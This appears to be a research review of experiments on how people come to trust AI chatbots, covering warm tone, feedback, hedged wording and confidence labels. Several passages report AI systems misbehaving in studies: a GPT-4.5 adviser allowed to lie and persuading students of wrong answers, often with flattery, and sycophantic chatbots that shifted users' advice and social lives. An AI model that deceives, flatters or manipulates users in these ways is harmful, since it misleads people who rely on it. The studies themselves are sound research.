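The same group's earlier study, *The Decision to Verify*, used questions that did have right answers, so it could measure over-reliance. Yazan and colleagues asked 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. A chatbot gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. Half the participants saw neutral answers, and the rest saw the same answers in a warmer tone, starting with "Amazing question!". Everyone could search the web or consult other chatbots.

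The researchers report that warmth makes people agree with wrong answers (p = 0.030). It had almost the same effect on agreement with right answers, which narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). For a typical participant, the published models imply these acceptance rates:

| | Neutral chatbot | Warm chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 75% | 85% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 35% | 53% |
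| Discrimination (d') | 1.05 | 0.98 |
| Acceptance bias (c) | −0.15 | −0.57 |

If these estimates are right, warmth made people more willing to accept any answer and hardly changed how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones. That would explain why warmth had no significant effect on how many questions people got right. The chatbot was right half the time, so the extra right answers people accepted roughly made up for the extra wrong ones.

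The size of the effect is very uncertain. When Yazan and colleagues analysed all the answers together, the effect of warmth on agreement was smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.077). They also adjusted for opinions that people gave after answering, such as how difficult they thought the question was for the chatbot, and warmth could have influenced those opinions.

Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth sways people when they are unsure because their sources disagree. They did not test this idea, and it doesn't explain why the effect was about as large when the chatbot was right.

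Warmth did not significantly change whether people visited other websites or consulted another AI, so there is no sign that it made them check less. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's tone when explaining how they decided whether to trust it, and four of them saw it as a bad sign. One complained that the chatbot was often wrong "despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor".

### Why do the results differ?

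Extra praise and emojis may do little to raise trust, partly because ordinary chatbots are already friendly. In the two experiments by Yazan and colleagues, people rated the warmth of the neutral versions at 4.5 and 4.8 out of 7, above the midpoint of the scale, and the warm versions at 5.4 and 5.7. In Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, trust rose between minimal and medium warmth but not between medium and maximal. If default friendliness already raises every participant's trust, experiments that only add more warmth could miss that effect.

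Different things also affect how much people say they trust an AI and how far they rely on it. Kadambi and colleagues found that warmth raised trust ratings, but did not test whether people followed the chatbot's advice. In the Harborview experiment, people who said they knew more about AI trusted the assistant's competence and honesty less, but were more likely to follow its lead.

The evidence of harm is stronger when the AI's answers change along with its tone. In Yazan and colleagues' experiments, greetings and emojis did not change the substance of the answers and had small or uncertain effects. Ibrahim's warm models gave more wrong answers, and Cheng's sycophantic chatbots gave different advice. The harm in these two cases does not depend on people trusting a warm AI more than a neutral one.

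Suppose a chatbot gets 20 of 100 questions wrong and its users accept half of its wrong answers, or 10 in all. If training for warmth raises the number of wrong answers to 27, users who are exactly as trusting as before will accept 13 or 14. Their trust is now too high, even though it hasn't risen, because the chatbot has become less accurate. If the warm tone also leads them to accept 60% of wrong answers, they will accept about 16.

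Finally, most of these experiments lasted a single session, which is too short for anyone to become attached to an AI. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. Over those three weeks, people who used a sycophantic AI became nearly as likely to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family, and they became less satisfied with their real social lives. When people could choose between styles of AI, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

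That last result complicates the idea of over-trust, because people may return to an AI for comfort without thinking highly of its judgement. A questionnaire about its reliability would not detect the risk in that case. They would still hear its advice more often, and Cheng's experiments suggest that even one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot can make people less willing to apologise. But people who ask an AI for advice may not follow it when it is wrong. To find out whether attachment makes people follow bad advice, researchers would need to give them some after weeks of use and compare them with people who had used a less agreeable AI for the same period.

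## Do users learn how reliable an AI is by using it?

People who use an AI for weeks could also learn how often it is wrong. If so, a fluent style or a friendly tone should matter less to them, because they could judge the AI by its record. In most of the experiments described so far, people had little chance to learn this because nobody told them which answers were right.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments. People relied less on an assistant with a poor record, but only when they found out the correct answer after each question.

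### Five questions and an adviser

The first experiment had 123 students and worked as follows:

1. Each student answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, choosing between two options and rating their confidence. One question asked whether a swimming pool's water level rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a canoe into the water. (It falls.)
2. The researchers picked four of these questions for the student to discuss: the two that the student had most confidently got right and the two that they had most confidently got wrong.
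3. The student discussed each question with "an advisor", which was GPT-4.5 in a messaging window. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. It argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group.
4. After each conversation, the student answered the question again and then saw the correct answer.
5. The last conversation was about a question the student had been very unsure of. This time the adviser always argued against the student's original answer, so it was right for about half the students in each group.

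The main measure was how many people switched to the adviser's answer on this final question. In the first experiment, people were so unsure that the researchers estimated about 40% would have switched by chance.

Experiment 2 repeated this with 128 students who never saw the correct answers. In Experiment 3, 420 students were randomly assigned to get feedback or not. The final question was the one each student had most confidently got right, so the adviser was always wrong. Instead of having a conversation, some students saw only a one-line hint stating the adviser's answer. Participants in Experiment 4 were adults recruited online, and the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. The final question was one that people had answered confidently, rightly or wrongly.

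| Experiment and adviser | Feedback? | Switched after an always-right record | Switched after a half-right record | Switched after an always-wrong record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: LLM conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: LLM conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: LLM conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: LLM conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: One-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
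| 3: One-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: LLM conversation | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: Human conversation | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The paper's abstract gives figures of 67% against 21% with feedback and 48% against 38% without it, which come from the conversations in experiment 3. Without feedback, the adviser's record had no detectable effect (p = 0.351), so the result does not show that people preferred the worse adviser.

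Feedback did not always make people cautious enough. In experiment 1, 61% of students followed an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row, although they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. They had little idea of the answer themselves, and may have felt that a poor adviser was better than none. In experiment 3, where students were sure of their own answer, 21% followed an adviser with the same record.

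### Is trust only ever lost?

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in LLMs starts high and is lost rather than gained. In experiment 4, the LLM persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with on the first question, before it had a track record. With a perfect record, it persuaded 90% on the final question, which was not a significant increase.

However, it had little room to rise. In experiment 3, where people were much harder to persuade, 67% of those who had seen feedback followed an adviser with a perfect record, compared with 38% of those who had not. By a rough calculation, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p of about 0.003). Feedback therefore seems to have increased trust in the good adviser as well as reducing trust in the bad one.

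But the good adviser's final answer was wrong, so feedback made these students more likely to give up a correct answer. They had good reason to trust the adviser, which had been right all four times before, including twice when they had been confidently wrong. Feedback on past answers can show people how often an AI is right, but not which of its next answers will be wrong.

### Why did people learn nothing without feedback?

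The experiments deliberately removed one clue to an adviser's reliability, how often it disagreed with people, and this left those without feedback very little to learn from. Half of the answers they discussed in the first four conversations were ones they had confidently got wrong, so an adviser that was always wrong agreed with them twice and disagreed twice, just like one that was always right. In everyday life, people's confident beliefs are probably right more often than that, so they can learn something from how often an AI contradicts them.

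Students still noticed some difference between good and bad advice. In experiment 3, students without feedback sided with the LLM in 81% of early disagreements when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. Students in experiment 2 also said that the always-right adviser made fewer mistakes. But neither group became less willing to follow the bad adviser on the final question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

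Colombatto and colleagues' participants, who never saw the correct answers either, likewise failed to learn how accurate their advice was.

### Hints, humans and flattery

People were much more likely to switch to the adviser's answer after a conversation (42% in experiment 3) than after a hint (17%). When people received feedback, a good record made both conversations and hints more persuasive, and the benefit was not significantly larger for conversations. People may therefore learn from an AI's record much as they would from any signal that is usually right, without building a relationship with the AI.

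In experiment 4, people ended up agreeing with the LLM in 83% of all conversations and with human advisers in 65%. This doesn't show that people prefer advice from machines. Nobody told them which kind of adviser they had, though 94% of those with the LLM guessed correctly. The LLM's messages were also about four times as long, and the human advisers were ordinary participants who often didn't know the answer, so a human expert would be a fairer comparison.

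People were also somewhat better at telling when a human adviser was right than when the LLM was, though the difference was not statistically significant. On the final question, human advisers persuaded 65% of people when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood, a d' of about 0.83. The LLM persuaded 78% and 63%, a d' of about 0.44.

Across all four experiments, LLMs were only somewhat more persuasive when they argued for the truth. On first and final questions, they won 81% of disagreements when they were right and 71% when they were wrong. This advantage was larger when people were more confident in their original answer. In Jones and colleagues' model, it was about 1 percentage point for someone who was 50% confident and 17 points for someone who was 90% confident. People who need an AI's help are usually unsure, so false claims may persuade them almost as easily as true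 ones.

Of the persuasive strategies the researchers looked for, flattery was most consistently associated with success. When the LLM flattered someone in its first message, its odds of persuading them were about 2.5 times as high (p = 0.003), after controlling for whether the person initially disagreed. The researchers did not randomly assign flattery, so it may not have caused the success. GPT-5 flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions, and still persuaded most people.

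All the evidence on learning without feedback comes from students at one American university. They got only about half the questions right to begin with, earned nothing for accuracy, and spent little more than a minute on each conversation in the first experiment. An LLM that tries to persuade people of a falsehood may also be harder to resist than one that gives a wrong answer by mistake. The experiments show how little people can learn under unfavourable conditions, but they don't measure how often everyday users accept errors.

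### Learning from many answers

Five questions give people little to learn from. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 people 50 rounds, with feedback after each. In each round, people watched coloured dots move for a second. An AI then said which colour had the most dots and how confident it was, and people judged whether it was right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful information.

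The AI was right half the time, and the researchers varied how its confidence related to its accuracy. The table shows how often people judged it correctly.

| The AI's stated confidence | First 10 rounds | Last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when it was wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for an AI that sounded too sure or too unsure. They had more difficulty when its confidence was reversed, so that it sounded surer when it was more likely to be wrong, and 44% of that group never really learned the pattern. An LLM's tone is a much weaker guide than the confidence shown here, which would have let someone who understood the pattern perfectly judge 97% of the answers correctly.

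Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model. If the AI states a confidence of c, the person expects it to be right with probability v:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how much notice they take of its confidence. After each round, they compare v with the outcome g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjust both numbers in proportion to the surprise, g − v. For b, the adjustment is:

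new b = old b + learning rate × (g − v)

People started with an average b of 0.60 and w of 0.69. Someone with these values would expect the AI to be right about 83% of the time when it stated 80% confidence. The surprise is 0.17 if the AI is right and −0.83 if it is wrong, so at the same learning rate, a confident error changes trust about five times as much as a confident correct answer. The learning rates differed between right and wrong answers, so the true ratio may be different. Feedback matters in this model because someone who never sees g has nothing to compare with their expectation.

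### How does trust recover after confident errors?

Trust that falls quickly after an error may take a long time to return. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. For each of 60 made-up questions, people saw an AI's answer and its confidence, judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then found out the truth.

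For one group, the AI's confidence was a good guide throughout to whether its answers were right. For a second group, it was a good guide for the first ten questions and the last 45, but in between the AI gave five wrong answers with high confidence. The second group bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in the first, and judged fewer answers correctly (78% compared with 89%). A third group saw five right answers given with low confidence instead, which reduced their bets less.

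After an AI made confident errors, users' judgement of its answers recovered more than their confidence did. In a follow-up experiment, people who saw nine such errors judged 72% of answers correctly up to question 40 and 84% afterwards, but their average bet rose only from 5.6 to 5.8 cents. People who saw no confident errors were betting 6.8 cents by then. A single confident error had no significant effect on bets.

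People could also bet that the AI was wrong, so a small bet means they were less sure they could tell whether its answer was right, not necessarily that they distrusted it. That seems sensible after several confident errors, since they couldn't know that the fault wouldn't come back. The average game lasted less than seven minutes, so the study can't show whether distrust would last until the next day.

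Distrust also spread to other subjects. When the AI made confident errors only in maths or only in trivia, people's bets fell by about 0.9 cents for that subject and 0.5 cents for the other. In Lee and See's terms, this is a problem of specificity. Generalising distrust in this way would be reasonable if the AI had a general fault, but it could lead people to reject good answers from an AI whose reliability varies between tasks, as LLMs' does.

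*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found a similar pattern when people made predictions with an AI that was, on average, more accurate than they were. Seeing the outcomes generally increased their trust and accuracy over time. But when they trusted the AI and it did worse than they would have, they trusted it less on the next task and made worse predictions. People who react strongly to a single error can therefore lose some of the benefit of a good system.

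### What if the chatbot corrects itself?

How users learn of an error may also affect their trust. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) had 120 people make small talk with a friendly chatbot called Drew, which then told them something false about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, Drew, a webpage or an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry corrected the error.

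Corrections from Drew, the webpage and Dr. Kerry changed people's beliefs about equally well. But people rated Drew's trustworthiness 5.6 out of 7 when it corrected itself, compared with 4.8 when the webpage or Dr. Kerry corrected it. They also thought Drew was more of an expert when it corrected itself.

Sen and Lee found that people trust a chatbot more if it corrects its own error than if something else does. They also conclude that only self-correction leaves a chatbot's credibility undamaged, but their experiment can't show that, because every participant saw an error and rated the chatbot only at the end. Even the chatbot that corrected itself may have lost some trust.

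That extra trust would be justified if Drew usually caught its own errors, but people saw it correct only one, and the researchers had scripted that correction. An LLM that corrects one mistake in a conversation may have missed several others, and a user who sees only the correction could overestimate how carefully it checks itself.

Apologies raise the same problem. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab and D'Cruz (2025) showed 162 people different apologies for chatbot errors, and people generally preferred those that explained what had gone wrong. This preference doesn't show that the chatbot will make fewer errors in future.

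### Why does everyday use teach so little?

In these experiments, people found out the truth within seconds. Jones and colleagues give several reasons why this rarely happens in everyday use. People mostly ask about things they don't already know, so they can't spot errors themselves. The results of financial, dietary or career advice may take months to appear. A failed job application could be due to the chatbot's advice, the applicant's experience or a stronger candidate. And some questions, such as who was to blame for an argument, never get a definite answer.

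Programming is one of the exceptions, because faulty code often fails as soon as someone runs it. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) followed students who used GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that writes code. After first using it in a lecture, 49% trusted it more and 17% trusted it less. After using it for longer, 39% trusted it more and 37% trusted it less. Longer use seems to have reduced their early enthusiasm, but the study doesn't show whether their trust moved closer to Copilot's actual reliability.

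Trust can also rise without much feedback. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), 302 people wrote with the help of an LLM, and their trust in it rose by an average of 0.11 points on a 7-point scale with each turn. Their confidence in their own ability fell by about the same amount. Writing has few clearly right or wrong answers, so the rise in trust may come more from familiarity than from evidence of accuracy. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) found that students who used ChatGPT more often trusted it more, while those who understood LLMs better trusted it less. These are correlations, and some students may use ChatGPT more because they already trust it.

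Even useful feedback on one task may not apply to the next. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes how users learn from experience which tasks an AI handles well. It assumes that users expect an AI to be similarly reliable on similar tasks. This expectation misleads them when the AI does well on one task and badly on another that looks much the same. The paper also considers only learning about one fixed version of a model, so when a company replaces the model, some of what users have learned may no longer be true.

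### What do people do when an answer is wrong?

If people rarely find out whether an AI was right, catching its errors may depend more on their habits than on their experience. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* looked for such habits in the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people. They had 15 minutes for each task: ranking survival equipment for the moon or a desert, summarising a scientific article, and planning a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted errors in the LLM's answers and measured how much these affected people's final work.

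Software grouped similar stretches of activity, and the researchers looked for groups whose members had let through unusually many or few errors. They describe five patterns:

- **Copying:** In the trip task, people who let through more errors typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who let through fewer did so one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards.
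- **Reading the task first:** Only people who let through fewer errors, or about an average number, spent time reading the instructions or the article near the start.
- **Going back to the LLM:** In the ranking task, people more affected by the errors returned to the LLM's answer for each item. Those less affected read it once and then ranked the items themselves.
- **Editing:** When summarising, people who let through fewer errors changed specific parts of the text. Those who let through more skimmed the page and pasted in long passages at the end.
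- **Hesitating:** Some people paused for a long time before writing to the LLM, typed and deleted text, and then accepted its answer anyway.

These patterns don't show that the habits caused the errors. The trip task measured over-reliance by counting the planted errors in the final plan, so people who copied more text would score higher almost by definition. The researchers also selected the patterns from 154 groups of activity, and only nine people showed the hesitation pattern. A company would need to test the patterns on new users before relying on them to detect carelessness.

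Real conversations show a similar difference between careful and careless use. Biswas and Lin looked at conversations with at least five user replies to checkable claims. In the most sceptical tenth, users questioned the AI in over 70% of those replies, compared with 28.7% overall.

Users who question one answer don't seem to become much more careful about the next. Overall, users were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question an answer if they had questioned the previous one, but most of this difference disappeared when Biswas and Lin compared replies within the same conversation. Their estimates then ranged from 3 points less likely to 8 points more likely, depending on the method. Some conversations contain a lot of questioning throughout, perhaps because of the user, the task or a poor run of answers.

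Of the conversations about technical help, 14.0% were in the sceptical tenth, the highest share for any topic, compared with 5.2% of those about writing. People may question an AI more when they can see that its advice has failed, which might explain the difference, but the transcripts can't confirm this.

The answers themselves also give users little help in judging the AI's reliability. In these conversations, 31.9% of the AI's answers referred to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a written-out web address. Some links may have been lost when the conversations were saved, and the software that detected references to authority made mistakes. Allowing for the software's mistakes, Biswas and Lin estimate that references to authority were 10 to 20 times as common as web addresses.

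Most research makes it hard to tell why people accept a wrong answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies relevant to chatbots that companies, hospitals and other organisations provide. It distinguishes between whether people doubt an answer, whether they check it, and whether they rely on it. People may also check an answer and still miss the error.

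All 18 studies in their table examined reliance, but by their classification only six examined checking and two examined doubt. Most of these studies therefore can't show whether someone who accepted an error never doubted it, doubted it but didn't check, or checked and missed it. People's own accounts don't settle this either. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), some people who said they checked everything an LLM told them also described accepting its summaries uncritically.

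Doubt alone may not be enough to make people reject a fault. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people who only suspected a fault usually accepted it anyway. Blanchard and colleagues found only weak and mixed evidence that general warnings change what people do, and they note that studies of real customers, patients or employees using these chatbots are rare.

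## Which ways of communicating bring trust into line with accuracy?

Feedback can teach people how reliable an AI is, but everyday users rarely get any, so they need some sign of reliability in the answer itself. The most direct sign is a statement of how sure the AI is. Designers have also tried making users think before they accept an answer, showing several answers at once, and removing humanlike wording.

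All of these remedies should be judged by whether people accept fewer of the AI's wrong answers without accepting fewer of its right ones. Sources had this effect in the experiment with the invented LLM Theta, and two-sided arguments may have had it in Palod and colleagues' study, but people in both still accepted many wrong answers.

### What a model knows and what people think it knows

When an LLM picks an answer, it assigns that answer a probability, which researchers can treat as the model's confidence. Chatbots don't normally show this number, so users have to guess from the wording how sure the model is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much information users miss as a result. The 301 participants each saw 40 answers to exam or trivia questions, with the LLM's explanation but not its confidence, and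 estimated the chance that each answer was right.

The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence in two ways. The first is calibration error. To calculate it, they grouped the answers by confidence, took the difference between the average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averaged these differences, weighted by group size. Suppose someone gives 60 answers a 90% chance of being right and 40 answers a 50% chance. If 60% of the first group and 50% of the second are right, the error is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.18.

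The second measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Like d', AUC measures discrimination. Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between people and the model on the first measure the calibration gap, and on the second the discrimination gap.

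| | GPT-3.5 (exam questions) | PaLM2 (exam questions) | GPT-4o-mini (trivia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (lower is better)** | | | |
| The model's own confidence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| People, ordinary explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| People, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| **AUC (higher is better)** | | | |
| The model's own confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
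| People, ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| People, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

With ordinary explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' confidence was a fairly useful guide. People were also much too confident in the answers to the exam questions, partly because the researchers chose a larger share of questions on which the models had low confidence than a user would normally ask. GPT-4o-mini, for example, got 85% of a large sample of trivia questions right but only 63% of those in the experiment. The choice of questions cannot explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

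In a second experiment, the explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence followed these phrases closely. When the phrase matched the model's confidence, the discrimination gap shrank by a third to two thirds. Assuming confidence follows bell curves, people's d', which measures how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.32–0.37 to 0.55–0.72.

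However, no participant used an AI that hedged appropriately throughout. The researchers showed the phrases regardless of the model's confidence, then kept only the judgements where the phrase happened to match it. They also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best results on the same data, which exaggerates the benefit. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.65 instead of 0.69, still better than the 0.59 for ordinary explanations.

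People got better at judging the exam answers, but they did not choose better answers themselves. They chose the LLM's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose another, they were right less often than the LLM (33% against 39%). Matched wording helped them see which answers were doubtful, but they didn't know the right ones and had nowhere to look them up. A user who can search the web or ask an expert may gain more from the same warning.

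Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) made people more confident than short ones (24 to 34 words), and short ones made them more confident than a bare statement like "I am sure that the answer is [A]". But people were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (AUC 0.54) than with bare statements (0.57). A company that makes its chatbot give longer explanations can therefore expect users to believe it more, even if the added length doesn't help them judge its answers.

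The researchers suggest two reasons why explanations sound more certain than the model's confidence level warrants. First, companies train LLMs on people's preferences, and people prefer long, detailed explanations. Second, once a model has written an answer, the most likely continuation may be text that supports it.

Asking a model to sound unsure can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts that stick together have the same velocity. When the researchers told it to explain briefly why it was unsure, it gave a muddled reason and then endorsed a wrong answer.

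### Does "I'm not sure" make people more careful?

Some of the researchers behind the Theta experiment had earlier studied what people do after an AI hedges. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions, and everyone could search the web. One group had no AI. The other three saw replies from an invented AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. One of these three groups saw no hedges. For another, half of the replies began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...". For the third, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but...".

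The researchers chose at random which replies to hedge, so a hedge gave no information about whether the answer was right. The table shows how often people's final answer matched the AI's. The last two columns are calculated from these estimates.

| Group and reply | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 | −0.82 |
| First-person group, reply without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 | −0.79 |
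| First-person group, reply with a hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 | −0.59 |
| Impersonal group, reply without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 | −1.04 |
| Impersonal group, reply with a hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 | −0.50 |

Within each group, a hedge made people less willing to accept both right and wrong answers, as expected when hedges are added at random. Random hedges would lead to worse decisions if the AI were usually right. For example, if it were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way, adding an impersonal hedge at random would reduce good decisions from about 89 to 80 in 100.

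People who saw first-person hedges gave more correct answers overall than people who saw none (72.8% against 63.9%, p < 0.01), and they accepted fewer wrong answers even when the reply had no hedge. Seeing some hedges may have made them check more. They said they had searched the web for 34% of hedged replies and 23% of unhedged replies. This could explain why even random hedges helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, since a search can reveal whether an answer is right. But the groups did not differ significantly in how often they searched the web overall, and the analysis that separated right from wrong answers was exploratory.

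Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones, whose overall effects on agreement and accuracy were not significant. But the evidence for a difference is weak. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they agreed with the AI. When the researchers compared hedged and unhedged replies within each group, the impersonal hedge reduced agreement more, from 84.7% to 70.9%. The first-person hedge reduced it from 79.5% to 73.4%, a drop that was not significant.

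The wording of a hedge may affect what people think caused the AI's uncertainty. About 21% of those who saw first-person hedges attributed it to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal hedges, who more often attributed it to a hard question or conflicting information. First-person hedges did not make the system seem more human. People who saw them were also less willing to use the system again (2.91 out of 5, against 3.25 with no hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones), so a company could lose users by choosing the wording that made people most accurate.

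Hedges slowed people down only a little. An impersonal hedge added about 23 seconds to a question, and a first-person hedge added 11, which was not a statistically significant increase. People without AI were the quickest, at 1.6 minutes a question compared with 2.1 for people whose AI did not hedge. They got 74.2% right, and compared well with AI users partly because the AI was wrong half the time.

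### How sure is "pretty sure"?

A hedge also needs to mean the same thing to the user as to the system. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an AI's answer after different opening phrases:

| Phrase | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
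| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People clearly distinguished strong doubt from certainty, but they responded very differently to phrases in between that look almost interchangeable. Every figure is a multiple of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements of each phrase, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

The same phrase can also mean different things in different conversations. In *REL-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had people play a trivia game in which they saw a question and the start of an AI's reply, such as "I'm pretty sure it's...", but never the answer. They could rely on the AI, gaining a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong, or they could say they would look the answer up, which scored no points. About 50 people took part in each of three experiments.

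In one experiment, people used one AI that usually sounded very confident and another that usually sounded unsure. When both used moderately confident phrases, people relied on the usually confident AI about 5 percentage points less than on the other. People may hear "I think it's" as a sign of doubt from a speaker who usually says "I'm certain", but as a sign of confidence from one who usually says "I'm not sure".

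In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on moderately confident phrases 58.5% of the time when the question was about college mathematics and 49.6% of the time when it was about law. The researchers suggest this is because people still think of computers as good at calculation.

These effects are real but small compared with the effect of the phrase itself. People relied on the confident AI's strongest phrases 95% of the time and on the unsure AI's weakest ones 10% of the time. The game shows that a company can't assign a fixed probability to a phrase and expect every user to understand it that way. Since nobody saw any answers, it can't show whether hedges help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

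Percentages look more exact than verbal labels but are also ambiguous. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight AI users, most of whom preferred percentages to labels like "high confidence". Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so they wouldn't need to. That reading would encourage over-reliance, which confidence ratings are meant to prevent.

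### Labels on right and wrong answers

Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American AI users, and 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot is unsure about health or medical advice. But confidence labels and sources had small effects when the researchers tested them on another 5,151 people.

Each person looked at a screenshot of one chatbot answer for at least 30 seconds. The answer explained how to care for a snake plant, solved a physics problem, or gave the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half the answers were wrong. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Some people saw only the answer, while others also saw icons for sources, a high- or low-confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), or sources with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt.

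People who saw an indication of confidence rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and that of wrong answers at 3.62. Their average ratings were also 3.77 when the AI expressed high confidence and 3.62 when it expressed low confidence. The AI's expressed confidence therefore affected ratings as much as whether the answer was right. Its effect was about the same for right and wrong answers, with no significant difference.

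If the effects simply add together, labels that were always right would have doubled the gap between right and wrong answers, from 0.15 to about 0.3 points, and labels that were always wrong would have removed it. Even perfect labels would have helped only a little, perhaps because people saw just one screenshot and had no experience of how accurate the labels were.

After the researchers told people whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference to trust. By then people didn't need an indicator to judge the answer, so this result doesn't mean the indicators failed.

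Trust fell more after a high-confidence label than after a low-confidence one, which Warren and colleagues see as a reason to be cautious about claiming confidence. But high-confidence labels had already raised trust, so some of the larger drop may only have cancelled out that rise. Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game is better evidence that confident errors do lasting damage, because its participants went on to judge more answers.

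One of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed suggested marking the doubtful parts of an answer. Users would then know which claims to check, whereas a single label applies to the whole answer. The results so far are mixed. Warren and colleagues describe one study in which highlighting based on factuality made answers easier to check. In another, highlighting the uncertain parts reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more correct answers, so it didn't bring trust into line with accuracy.

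### Does an AI know when it is wrong?

Wording can't bring trust into line with accuracy if the model is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. Yona, Geva and Matias argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) that LLMs have improved mainly by learning more facts, and much less by learning which facts they don't know.

They stress that good calibration isn't enough. A model that is right 60% of the time and says "60% confident" after every answer is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help users choose which answers to check. For that, its confidence has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In the studies they reviewed, the AUC of models' confidence was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions, and the figures from Steyvers and colleagues fall within that range.

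This limits what honest wording can achieve. If confidence follows bell curves, a user who knows nothing about the subject and can't check anything, but understands the model's confidence perfectly, would have a d' between 0.74 and 1.47. With a neutral threshold, they would still accept 23% to 36% of wrong answers and reject the same share of right ones. That would be clearly better than the d' of about 0.34 that Steyvers's participants achieved with ordinary explanations.

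A model could instead refuse to answer when it is unsure. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and refuses enough questions to bring its error rate down to 5%. The table shows how many correct answers the model would also withhold.

| AUC of the model's confidence | Right answers lost |
|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% |
| 0.85 | About 28% |
| 0.95 or more | Less than 5% |

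Companies are often unwilling to lose so many right answers. In a comparison of leading models on questions about obscure facts, most refused few questions and gave many wrong answers.

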